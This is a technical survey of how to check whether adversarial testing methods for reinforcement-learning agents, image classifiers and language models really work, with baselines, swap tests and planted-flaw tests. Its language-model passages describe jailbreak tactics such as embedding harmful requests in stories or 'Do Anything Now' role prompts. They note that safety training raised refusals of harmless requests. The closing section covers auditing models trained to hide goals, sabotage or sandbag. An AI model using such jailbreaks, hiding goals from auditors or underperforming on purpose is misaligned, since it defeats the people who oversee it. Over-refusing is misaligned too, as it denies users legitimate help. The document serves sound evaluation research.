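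The method that finds the most crashes can also find the least varied ones. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into 2 groups based on the car's behavior, while random testing's 157 fell into 6.2 groups. In the study, two crashes count as different if their starting conditions or paths differ at all, so slight variations on one failure can make the total much larger.

An earlier replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), compared MDPFuzz with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests for each method. MDPFuzz found more failures on six tasks and about the same number on the seventh, a simulated moon landing. This agrees with its good results per test in the later study.

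The replication found no benefit from MDPFuzz's main feature, a statistical model that estimates how unfamiliar each test is. A simpler version without the model found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, and 175 percent more on one of them, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The original researchers had reported the opposite after giving both versions equal time. Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in the original code and suspect that the researchers left the model's calculations running in the simpler version, where they served no purpose. This would have slowed the simpler version and made the equal-time comparison unfair.

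### Random levels in environment design

In environment design, an adversary chooses the levels an agent trains on, and the baseline draws levels uniformly at random. The goal is a better agent, so researchers compare the trained agents rather than counting failures during training.

Many of these adversaries try to maximize *regret*, the difference between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

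$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level, and $U_\theta$ is the discounted return. Regret is zero on an impossible level because even the best policy fails on it. Using regret therefore avoids the earlier problem of an adversary that minimized the agent's return and kept choosing unsolvable levels.

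The best possible return is usually unknown, so researchers approximate it. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested several leading methods on JaxNav, a simulation of robots navigating to a goal using laser range readings. In the version with several robots, none of these methods outperformed training on random levels.

To find out why, they took 2,500 levels from the single-robot version, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. They compared the adversaries' scores with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. The value of $p(1-p)$ measures how much the agent can still learn, and it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. MaxMC, a common score, had no correlation with this measure and rose slightly with the success rate, so the adversary often chose levels that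 the agent had already mastered.

MaxMC scores a level by taking the highest return the agent has achieved on it and subtracting the agent's estimate of its expected return. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that these estimates are poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. If reaching the goal is worth 1, and the agent always succeeds on a level but estimates its return at only 0.6, the level scores 0.4 even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. A level the agent has never solved scores at most zero, because its highest return so far is zero.

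Their replacement tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trains on equal numbers of these and new random levels. It beat both the existing methods and purely random levels on four sets of tasks. Because the method needs extra simulation, Rutherford and colleagues reduced the number of training updates on two of the four to keep the total computing time equal to that of a leading competitor. With several robots, they kept the number of updates equal instead, which gave the new method more simulated experience.

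True regret performed well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the problem was the approximations. Researchers have continued to work on improving them, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

### Signs that an attacker has not learned

A flat learning curve is the easiest sign to check, but the curve should show the rate of new failures, which is more informative than a running total. Ul Haq and colleagues saw MORLOT's lead over random search widen during the four hours and suggested that MORLOT was still learning. But a running total of violations also rises under random search, and a baseline that misses most collisions will fall further behind whether or not the attacker learns anything.

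MORLOT begins with random actions and gradually reduces their share to 10 percent over the first 48 minutes, so its early actions can serve as a random baseline. If learning helps, failures should come faster after that period than at the start. The same code detects failures before and after learning, so a wrong setting for a separate baseline cannot distort this comparison. In the tests with vehicle collisions as the only goal, Q-learning found collisions at the same rate as random search for all four hours. The deep Q-network matched random search for about 50 minutes and then found more collisions on two of the three routes.

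A curve can also be flat because the attacker started out well trained and had little left to learn, or because the target has no weaknesses within the budget.

States that never recur are a clear warning sign for an attacker that uses a table, and researchers can detect them by plotting the number of rows in the table against the number of steps. A neural network has no rows, but researchers can look at which actions it chooses. Q-learning chose all 17 actions about equally often, although after 48 minutes it was supposed to take 90 percent of its choices from the table. The deep Q-network clearly preferred some actions, but that alone does not show useful learning, because it also had clear preferences in the pedestrian tests, where it did worse than random search on two routes.

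The third sign is a *reward that rises without more failures*. On the left turn, the deep Q-network steadily reduced the distance between the vehicles, which improved the distance part of its reward, but it caused fewer collisions than random search. Its total reward stayed below that of random search because it earned fewer collision bonuses. A researcher who plotted only the distance would have seen good progress. On the straight road, the distance did not fall, so the same researcher would have seen no progress, even though the attacker caused about twice as many collisions as random search.

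## Single-agent baselines: training without an opponent

Random testing shows whether an attacker finds more failures than chance. It does not show whether a target becomes more robust by training against that attacker. To find out, researchers train one side without the other and compare the results. Several different comparisons go by the name of single-agent baseline:

| What the researcher trains | Compared with | Question |
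|---|---|---|
| The target, with no disturbance | The target trained with an adversary | Did the adversary add anything? |
| The target, in random noise or randomized physics | The target trained with an adversary | Does it help to optimize the disturbance, or is variety enough? |
| The target, on a fixed set of attacks | The target trained with an attacker that keeps learning | Does it matter that the attacker adapts? |
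| The attacker, against a frozen target | The attacker from joint training | Did joint training leave the attacker weak? |

Beating one baseline does not show that an adversary beats the others. An adversary can make a target much more robust than training without an opponent would and still be no better than random noise.

### The target trained alone

Developers normally choose the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, that give the highest reward. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that this fails when an adversary is present, because a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low one may mean that the agent was weak. They therefore scored every agent on tasks with no adversary and altered physics.

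Vinitsky and colleagues chose the training settings using validation tasks that change the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of all its parts. For Hopper, both range from 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value. They then tested the finished agents on eight held-out tasks. One of these has high friction on the torso and foot and low friction everywhere else.

The adversary in these experiments adds an action to the agent's at every step, with at most a quarter of the agent's strength. Some agents trained with one adversary. Others trained with a population of three or five, one of which was chosen at random for each episode. Another group trained without an adversary but with domain randomization, which draws a new mass and friction from the validation ranges for each episode. Every method used the same number of simulator steps, and the returns below are averages over ten training runs.

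| Robot and tasks | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Randomized physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
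| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Hopper's validation tasks, agents trained with one adversary did 7 percent worse than agents trained with none. Pinto and colleagues had earlier found that a single adversary helped when mass and friction changed. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the earlier adversary was designed to apply forces to carefully chosen parts of the robot.

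Training with one adversary nearly doubled the average return on Hopper's held-out tasks, but the gain came from only five of the eight, where the return rose from about 420 to about 1,170. On the other three, it was about 560 without an adversary and 500 with one. Even three or five adversaries raised it only to about 600 on those three tasks, while randomized physics raised it to about 1,680. Training with adversaries evidently protected the robot against some changes in friction but hardly at all against others.

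Comparing only average returns can also miss a benefit. On Half-Cheetah's held-out tasks, training with a single adversary changed the average return by only 1 percent, but it reduced the spread of returns on all eight tasks, and by more than half on five of them. On the task that was hardest for agents trained alone, those agents earned 4,400 with a standard deviation of 2,160, while agents trained with a single adversary earned 5,110 with a standard deviation of 730. A developer who worries mainly about bad outcomes might well prefer the agents trained with an adversary.

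Results on these tasks don't establish why an adversary failed to help. The adversary may have been weak, or it may have trained the agent against the wrong disturbances, since adding to the agent's actions cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction.

### How one adversary can reduce robustness

Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary creates wind from the north or south. If the wind in a given situation always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north. It keeps pushing when the adversary is gone and may become unstable.

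A small calculation shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the wind $w$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the robot applies a constant force $c$, and its loss is $(w+c)^2$.

| Training | Force the robot learns | Loss in training | Loss in still air | Loss in the worst wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One adversary, always $w=+1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Two adversaries with opposite winds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

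Training with one adversary gives a perfect training loss but the largest worst-case loss. If training continued, the adversary would switch to the other side and the robot would follow. Vinitsky and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such alternation can cycle without settling. Two opposite adversaries remove the harmful push, although the training loss is worse. The robot in this calculation can do nothing more, but a real one could also learn to walk more carefully.

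Making the single adversary random does not solve the problem. In robot control, a policy usually draws each action from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can counteract its average. With a wide curve, gusts come from both sides, and the robot learns that they cancel out over time. The robot doesn't learn to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown side in either case. A population of adversaries can teach this because the robot faces the same adversary for a whole episode.

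Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. They also suggest that a larger group may be more likely to include a strong adversary. On Hopper's held-out tasks, however, the return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary got a smaller share of the training.

### The swap test

The *swap test* checks whether an agent has learned to resist disturbances in general or only its own adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents and adversaries in separate runs that differed only in their random seed. They then tested each agent for 20 episodes against the adversary from every run.

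Agents trained with a single adversary earned a high return against that adversary but did extremely badly against any other. The others had the same budget and interfered in the same way, so these agents were not robust even to the type of disturbance they had trained on. This failure therefore can't be due to the wrong type of disturbance, as a weak result on the friction tasks could be. A researcher would normally report the return against the agent's own adversary at the end of training, which would not reveal the problem.

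Agents trained with three adversaries kept a high return after the swap. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in those runs may have been weaker. Each took part in only about a third of the episodes. They argue that the robustness is real because the same agents also did better on the tasks with changed physics. A more direct test would use adversaries from the single-adversary runs, which had about three times as much practice, but the published swaps exchange adversaries only between runs of the same type.

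The test requires no new training because all the models already exist. It can show that an agent is fragile, but passing it is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an adversary newly trained against that agent, since none of the swapped adversaries trained against the agent they face.

### Random disturbance and randomized physics

An agent trained alone in a normal simulator encounters very little variety, so an adversary might help just by adding some. Randomizing the simulator's physics adds variety without an opponent, and agents trained this way beat every adversarial method on Hopper and Ant. They had a deliberate advantage, because they trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the validation tasks used.

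On Half-Cheetah, training with randomized physics did far worse than training with no variation. Friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times normal, and the agents did well on slippery ground but sacrificed performance in other conditions. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that maximizing average performance encourages this tradeoff. When they used a range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead, randomized physics produced the most robust agents.

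The trade-off can explain at most part of the result. The validation score is an average over the range used in training, yet agents trained without any variation scored 5,659 on it, while agents trained with randomized physics scored 3,864. So a much better solution to the training problem existed, and training failed to find it. A researcher who used this run as the only baseline would have concluded that optimized disturbance is far better than variety, even though the baseline had just trained badly.

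Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated racing car to make a closer comparison. The agent drove undisturbed for the first 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward if an adversary interfered from the start. After that, for every ten steps the agent took, the car took one random action in some runs and one action chosen by a learned adversary in others. The disturbances therefore had the same strength, frequency and starting time, and differed only in how the action was chosen.

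The score in the table counts only crashes and getting stuck. Each one subtracts 2.5 points, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Disturbance in training | Tested with none | Tested with random actions | Tested with a learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Random actions in training helped most when nothing disturbed the car in the test, but they helped little when something did. Training with the learned adversary roughly halved the losses under both kinds of disturbance. The agent trained this way did better even in the test with random actions, where the agent trained with random actions had the advantage. The last column alone would be weak evidence, since the adversary in that test is similar to the one the agent trained against. The paper reports average best scores,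 which may overstate how well all three agents performed.

Pan and colleagues explain that random actions rarely cause a crash because a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction. In another version, the agent avoided actions on which its ten estimates of future reward disagreed, and the adversary sought out those actions. When tested with a learned adversary, this cautious agent scored −0.1 if it had trained with a learned adversary and −2.0 if it had trained with random actions.

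The advantage was much smaller in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trained teams of agents for StarCraft battles. Some teams trained with the random attacks described earlier, either noise in one agent's observations or an occasional random action. Others used the method of Zhang and colleagues (2021) to train against a learned attacker that alters observations. The table gives the average win rate over six test conditions, one with no attack and five with different attacks.

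| Units on each side | No disturbance | Noise in observations | Random actions | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 53.1% | 55.4% | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 62.2% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 74.9% |
| 5 mixed units | 54.7% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| 8 marines | 57.3% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 65.4% |
| 9 mixed units | 70.7% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| 10 mixed units | 59.0% | 70.6% | 72.3% | 74.7% |

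The better of the two random methods matched or slightly beat the learned attacker in the three smallest battles. The learned attacker led in the three largest, but by at most 6 percentage points. Training with the learned attacker could also prepare teams less well for failures that no attacker causes. When the experimenters disabled one randomly chosen unit in the largest battle, teams trained with random actions won 81.2 percent of the time, those trained with the learned attacker 65.6 percent, and those trained without disturbance 51.0 percent.

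None of these teams was robust to a stronger attack that the paper introduces. The attack splits a team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and changes some actions to disrupt their cooperation. Against it, teams trained with noise won at most 11.4 percent of battles, and teams trained with the learned attacker won at most 24.0 percent. Teams trained against the same kind of attack won 78.3 to 91.7 percent. The near tie between noise and the learned attacker was therefore probably due more to the attacker's weakness than to the value of training with noise.

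The stronger attack introduces a new kind of disturbance, hiding parts of an observation, and optimizes which parts to hide. Either could explain its success as a training method. To separate them, the experimenters also trained agents with randomly chosen parts hidden. In the eight-marine battle with one unit disabled, random hiding improved on ordinary training, but less than optimized hiding did, so both the kind of disturbance and the optimization seem to have helped.

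### The attacker trained alone

During joint training, the target changes after every update, so an attack that worked earlier may stop working. Freezing the target removes this difficulty. The target then becomes part of the attacker's environment, which leaves an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Gleave and colleagues set out the reduction for an attacker that acts through its own behavior. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the attacker takes action $a$ and the target takes action $b$. A frozen target chooses $b$ with a fixed probability $\pi(b\mid s)$. From the attacker's side, the probability of reaching $s'$ is then

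$$T_{\text{attacker}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The attacker's expected reward follows from the same averaging.

Suppose a blocker lies down in front of a frozen runner, who steps left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. The runner falls after half of the steps to the left and a tenth of those to the right. Lying down therefore makes the runner fall with probability

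$$0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1=0.38.$$

This number stays the same while the runner is frozen. If the runner kept learning and eventually stepped left only 20 percent of the time, the number would drop to 0.18, and the blocker's earlier experience would be misleading.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) starts from the same reduction and trains an extra network to imitate the frozen target, which helps the attacker learn. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the reduction to attackers that perturb the target's interaction with its environment. It proves that the best such attack on a frozen target achieves the optimal return in the attacker's one-player problem.

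The attacker usually does not know the target's policy, so it has to learn by trial and error. If the target has a memory, the contents of that memory are also part of the state. The sumo wrestlers and penalty kickers in Gleave and colleagues' experiments had memories that the attacker could not see.

The targets' ordinary opponents had trained jointly with them, so the experiments also compare joint training with training alone. The targets had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps, and each new attacker trained for 20 million. In the blocking game, the new attacker did far better than the jointly trained opponents, so joint training had left a serious weakness unexploited. But the jointly trained opponents did better against two of the three humanoid sumo wrestlers, so an attacker trained alone is not always stronger. A researcher should report the most successful attacker available.

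The two kinds of opponent also had different goals. The jointly trained ones had practiced against random old versions of their opponents, so they had to beat a range of players, while the new attackers needed to beat only one. The attackers' success shows that this one player was weak, but not that joint training had failed at its own goal.

A frozen target can also make an attacker repetitive. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a frozen language model and compared it with the attacker from their self-play method, Self-RedTeam. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone embedded the request in a detailed setting or story in 214 of 248 cases (86.3 percent). No single tactic accounted for more than 29.8 percent of the self-play attacker's cases.

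They summarize the variety with an effective number of tactics,

$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. Five tactics used equally often would give 5. The self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the attacker trained alone 1.9.

This collapse makes sense because a tactic that works on a frozen target keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find another. In self-play, the target learns to resist the tactic, and the attacker has to find a new one. Training an attacker alone may therefore be a good way to find out whether a target has a weakness, but it may not produce much varied training material.

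The attacker trained alone kept a high success rate, but the result does not show which attacker is stronger, because the two faced different targets during training. A fair comparison would have both attack the same frozen target. Liu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the self-play attacks, which is how unlikely the attacks were under the original model, and reported a rise from 8.62 to 24.74. Their main text attributes the lower figure to the attacker trained alone, but their appendix attributes it to the untrained model. If the appendix is right, this comparison does not include the attacker trained alone.

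### The defender trained on fixed requests

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without an attacker, on a fixed set of requests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of test prompts. The last two columns show how often each model answered harmless requests that looked suspicious. Both training methods included ordinary conversations to keep the models useful.

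| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers, defender alone | Harmful answers, self-play | Harmless requests answered, defender alone | Harmless requests answered, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
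| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play did better on harmful requests than training the defender alone for all five models, but defender-only training achieved well over half of the improvement each time. Comparing self-play only with the untrained model would not have revealed this. Self-play also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests, slightly for the first four and considerably for the last, so part of its gain may come from refusing more often in general.

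The benefit largely disappears on another test, which uses "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Four of the five models did better on this test when the defender had trained alone, each by less than 1 percentage point. The fifth, a Llama model with its refusals removed, did better with self-play.

Liu and colleagues describe the baseline as training on static attacks, but their account of the data suggests that the defender trained alone saw only plain requests. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the requests and the rest stayed plain. The two conditions therefore differ both in whether requests are disguised and in whether the attacker adapts. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a researcher could save the rewritten requests from a self-play run and train a new defender on that fixed set.

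Liu and colleagues also tested their models with attack programs that adjust to the target's replies. Self-play cut the success rate of one such program, PAIR, against the 14B model from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. They report these results only for the self-play model and the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a defender trained alone would have achieved.

### Tuning, data and other unequal conditions

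A common objection to these comparisons is that one side may have won because it was better tuned or saw more data. Matching the total number of simulator steps does not always equalize the data. In Vinitsky and colleagues' method, every episode trains both the target and an adversary, so a target trained alone for the same number of steps gets the same amount of training. In Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme, the adversary learns from separate episodes that do not train the target, so a target trained alone for the same total number of steps would get more training. The best solution is to run two baselines, one matched on total simulator steps and one matched on the steps that train the target.

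Self-RedTeam used 50 percent more training samples than the defender trained alone, and in runs without the ordinary conversations, training took 44 to 48 percent longer. Half of the requests go through the attacker first and produce two samples, one for each role, which would account for the extra 50 percent. The defender's role may therefore have had no more practice, but both roles share one network, which learned from more samples in total. More of the same data might not have helped the defender trained alone, since it quickly became almost perfect on its training requests, but training it for longer would have shown whether it did.

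Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of six runs will be about 127 points above the average, and the best of 100 runs about 250 points. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this effect, but not the real benefit of a longer search. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each method a search of the same size on the same validation tasks, then ran the chosen settings with ten seeds.

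Tuning was less equal in the StarCraft experiments. The researchers tuned only the settings that their own method adds, including the number of agents under attack, and they compared those settings partly on tests with a disabled unit, which also appear in the final results. Tuning is unlikely to explain all of their method's lead, which often exceeds 60 percentage points under the strongest attack. Tuning matters more for the small differences between noise and the learned attacker. The learned attacker has a learning rate and other settings, while noise has almost nothing to tune, so careful tuning might have put the learned attacker ahead.

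The baseline's disturbances should also match the adversary's in size, frequency and starting time, as they did in Pan and colleagues' driving experiment. Randomized physics cannot be matched to an adversary in this way, because a change in friction and a push on a joint have no common scale. When the baseline uses randomized physics, held-out tasks are therefore especially important, and they should not closely resemble either agent's training conditions.

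An unequal comparison can still be informative if the side with the advantage loses. On Half-Cheetah, agents trained with randomized physics had direct access to the validation ranges but still did worse than agents trained without any variation, so a lack of relevant data cannot explain their failure. Gleave and colleagues' blocker had far less training than its target, so extra experience cannot explain its success. The blocker did have other advantages, including a search over 100 random combinations of settings and only one opponent to beat.

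## Testing an attacker on weaknesses known to exist

Comparing attackers shows whether one does better than another, or better than chance. If every attacker fails, the comparison cannot show whether the target is robust or the attackers are all weak. A researcher can find out by deliberately adding a flaw to the target and running the same attacker again. If the attacker misses the flaw, the failure must be due to the attacker, because the flaw is known to exist.

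In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended a simple version of this test, trying any new attack on models built to be insecure. This catches attacks that don't work on any model. But an attack can work well on an ordinary network and fail on a defended one because the defense interferes with the attack's calculations. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore plant a flaw in the defended network itself.

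### The binarization test

Their test is for image classifiers whose last layer is linear, as it is in most networks. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. The test keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer, or readout, that can give only two answers:

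$$h(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot\phi(x)+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights $w$ and the threshold $b$ are different for every test image. For each image, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw many random points inside the region that the budget allows, a little away from its edge. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999.
2. Draw a point on the edge of the region. They usually drew only one and placed it at a corner, where every color value has changed by the full limit.
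3. Run all these points and the original image through the earlier layers and record their features.
4. Train the new readout to answer 0 for the original image and the inner points and 1 for the corner point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
5. Attack the new network, starting from the original image, with the same attack and settings as in the original evaluation.

The corner point is within the budget and the model classifies it differently from the original image, so at least one successful perturbation exists. The attack's score is the share of images for which the attack finds a successful perturbation. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 95 percent.

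Keeping the earlier layers matters because they usually contain whatever might obstruct an attack, such as an operation that causes gradient masking. An attack that fails on the original network because of the obstruction will probably fail on the modified one for the same reason. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new readout so that its outputs have the same range as the old readout's, since very large or very small outputs can make a weak attack fail.

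### Setting the difficulty

An attack could pass just because the planted flaw is easy to hit. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack, which samples points from the allowed region and succeeds if any of them gets the answer 1. They recommend roughly as many samples as the real attack makes queries, so an attack with 20 steps would be compared with 20 random points. In their own experiments they used 400 points, half of them corners of the region, because including corners raised the random attack's success rate considerably.

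A small target is enough for random sampling to do well. If 0.35 percent of the sampled points get the answer 1, the chance that at least one of 400 does is

$$1-(1-0.0035)^{400}\approx 75\%.$$

An attack that scores 95 percent on such a test has shown little more than an ability to try many points.

The researcher can make the test harder by using more inner points, or by changing $b$ to move the dividing line closer to the corner point. Either change leaves fewer points that count as a success. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this with three attacks on one defense. These attacks had reduced the original network's accuracy to 32.32, 8.16 and 0.71 percent. As the dividing line moved toward the corner point, the random attack and the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

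A test can also be too hard. If the planted flaw is much harder to find than the network's natural flaws, an adequate attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The random attack limits how easy the test can be made. If the real attack passes only at a setting where random sampling does about as well, the real attack has failed the test.

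### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses with stronger attacks, which confirms that the original attacks were too weak. Nobody had yet broken the other two, so the test's results for them were predictions, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke both.

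One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose evaluation scored only 4 percent on the test because of a mistake in the code. Some of the network's layers rescale their inputs using running averages, and the code let these averages change during the attack, which changed the network itself. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100 percent. On the real defense, it reduced accuracy from the published 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

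The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In the evaluation of a defense called EMPIR, the attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The binarization test cannot detect this mistake because the modified network always labels the original image correctly.

The other pass came from a test that was too easy. The random attack succeeded on more than 75 percent of images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner points to 9,999. That score was enough to show that this pass was unreliable.

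### Defenses that detect attacks

Three of the 13 defenses added a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to change the classifier's answer without setting off the detector. These defenses need two versions of the test.

In the *regular* version, the researcher redraws the corner point until the detector accepts it, so that a successful perturbation that escapes detection exists. However, the developers tuned the detector for the original classification task, and it may reject almost nothing in the new one. An attack that ignores the detector could therefore pass the test.

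The *inverted* version reverses the detector's decisions. The researcher plants a point that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it finds a rejected point that changes the classifier's answer. An attack that takes account of the detector can aim for accepted points in one version and rejected points in the other, but one that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both.

The original attack on ML-LOO, the second newly broken defense, targeted only the classifier. It scored 26 percent on the regular version of the test and 63 percent on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also makes the network's features resemble those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 99 percent on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

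### Sanity checks on the original target

Researchers can also check for signs of a faulty attack without modifying the target. The first four passive checks below correspond to Athalye and colleagues' signs of misleading gradients, but an attack can also fail them for other reasons.

| What should happen | Why | Likely fault if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation always succeeds | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | The search gets stuck, or the tester has set it up wrongly |
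| Success rises with the budget until it reaches 100 percent | A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does | The search misses solutions that it could reach before |
| A many-step attack beats a single-step one | It can correct its course after each step | The many-step attack contains an error or takes steps of the wrong size |
| A gradient attack beats random search | It has more information about the target | The target's gradients are misleading |
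| Doubling the number of steps adds no successes | A finished search has nothing left to gain | The attack stops too early |

The check with unlimited perturbation is like testing on a planted flaw, because a successful attack certainly exists. Even a limit of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, which leaves the classifier no better than guessing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also advises testers to compare attacks image by image. A gradient attack may succeed more often overall but fail on some images where random search succeeds, and testers can use those images to find out what is going wrong.

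Advice of this kind had limited effect. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that researchers later found flawed evaluations of 13 defenses published after the guide. Their response was to automate the checks. Their program monitors an attack as it runs and looks for six problems:

- The gradient is zero, or the computer cannot calculate it.
- Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10 percent or more on average, so the gradient is unreliable.
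- The attack finds a successful perturbation, moves on and returns a later one that fails. The standard versions of projected gradient descent in four popular software libraries had this fault.
- The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The attack fools a simplified copy of the target but not the target itself.
- The attack fails even with unlimited perturbation.

Each problem has a suggested repair, such as averaging the loss over many nearby images when the gradient is unreliable. The table shows how far accuracy under attack fell after Pintor and colleagues repaired the evaluations of five defenses, using 100 images for each defense.

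| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unreliable gradients and discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression step | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search stopped early or got stuck | 75% | 3% |

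The program raised no alarm for a network with standard adversarial training, which kept 48 percent accuracy.

Passive checks can be hard to interpret, though. Pintor and colleagues tested six more models, most of them from a public ranking of robust classifiers. Even with unlimited perturbation, the attacks failed on at least 2 of 10 images for every model, and on all 10 for one. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack may search well close to an image and badly far from it, so these failures do not show how much a better attack would lower accuracy within the perturbation budget.

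These indicators cover only known faults in attacks that use gradients. The binarization test works with any kind of attack and can expose unknown faults, but a low score does not reveal the cause. The two approaches therefore work well together.

### Planted behaviors in language models

With language models, researchers usually plant a behavior by training a model to show it, and often also train the model to hide it. The attacker is an auditor, either a person or another language model, that has to discover the behavior.

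*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) tested automated auditors on several planted behaviors, including a goal that the model had learned to keep secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country's interests, and trained each in four ways to produce 56 models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used two models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities and three harmless ones.

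| Study | Auditor | Planted behaviors or models found |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Investigating agent, one run | Hidden goal in 13% of runs |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Many investigating agents with pooled findings | Hidden goal in 42% of attempts |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Agent that holds many test conversations | 7 of 10 |
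| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent that can only chat with the model | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with the best additional tool | 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent and a human researcher | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, not allowed to train the models | 1 of 2 |

These rates are not directly comparable. In AuditBench, the agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any one is right, whereas the agent that found 7 of 10 behaviors produces many suspicious conversations that a person then has to read.

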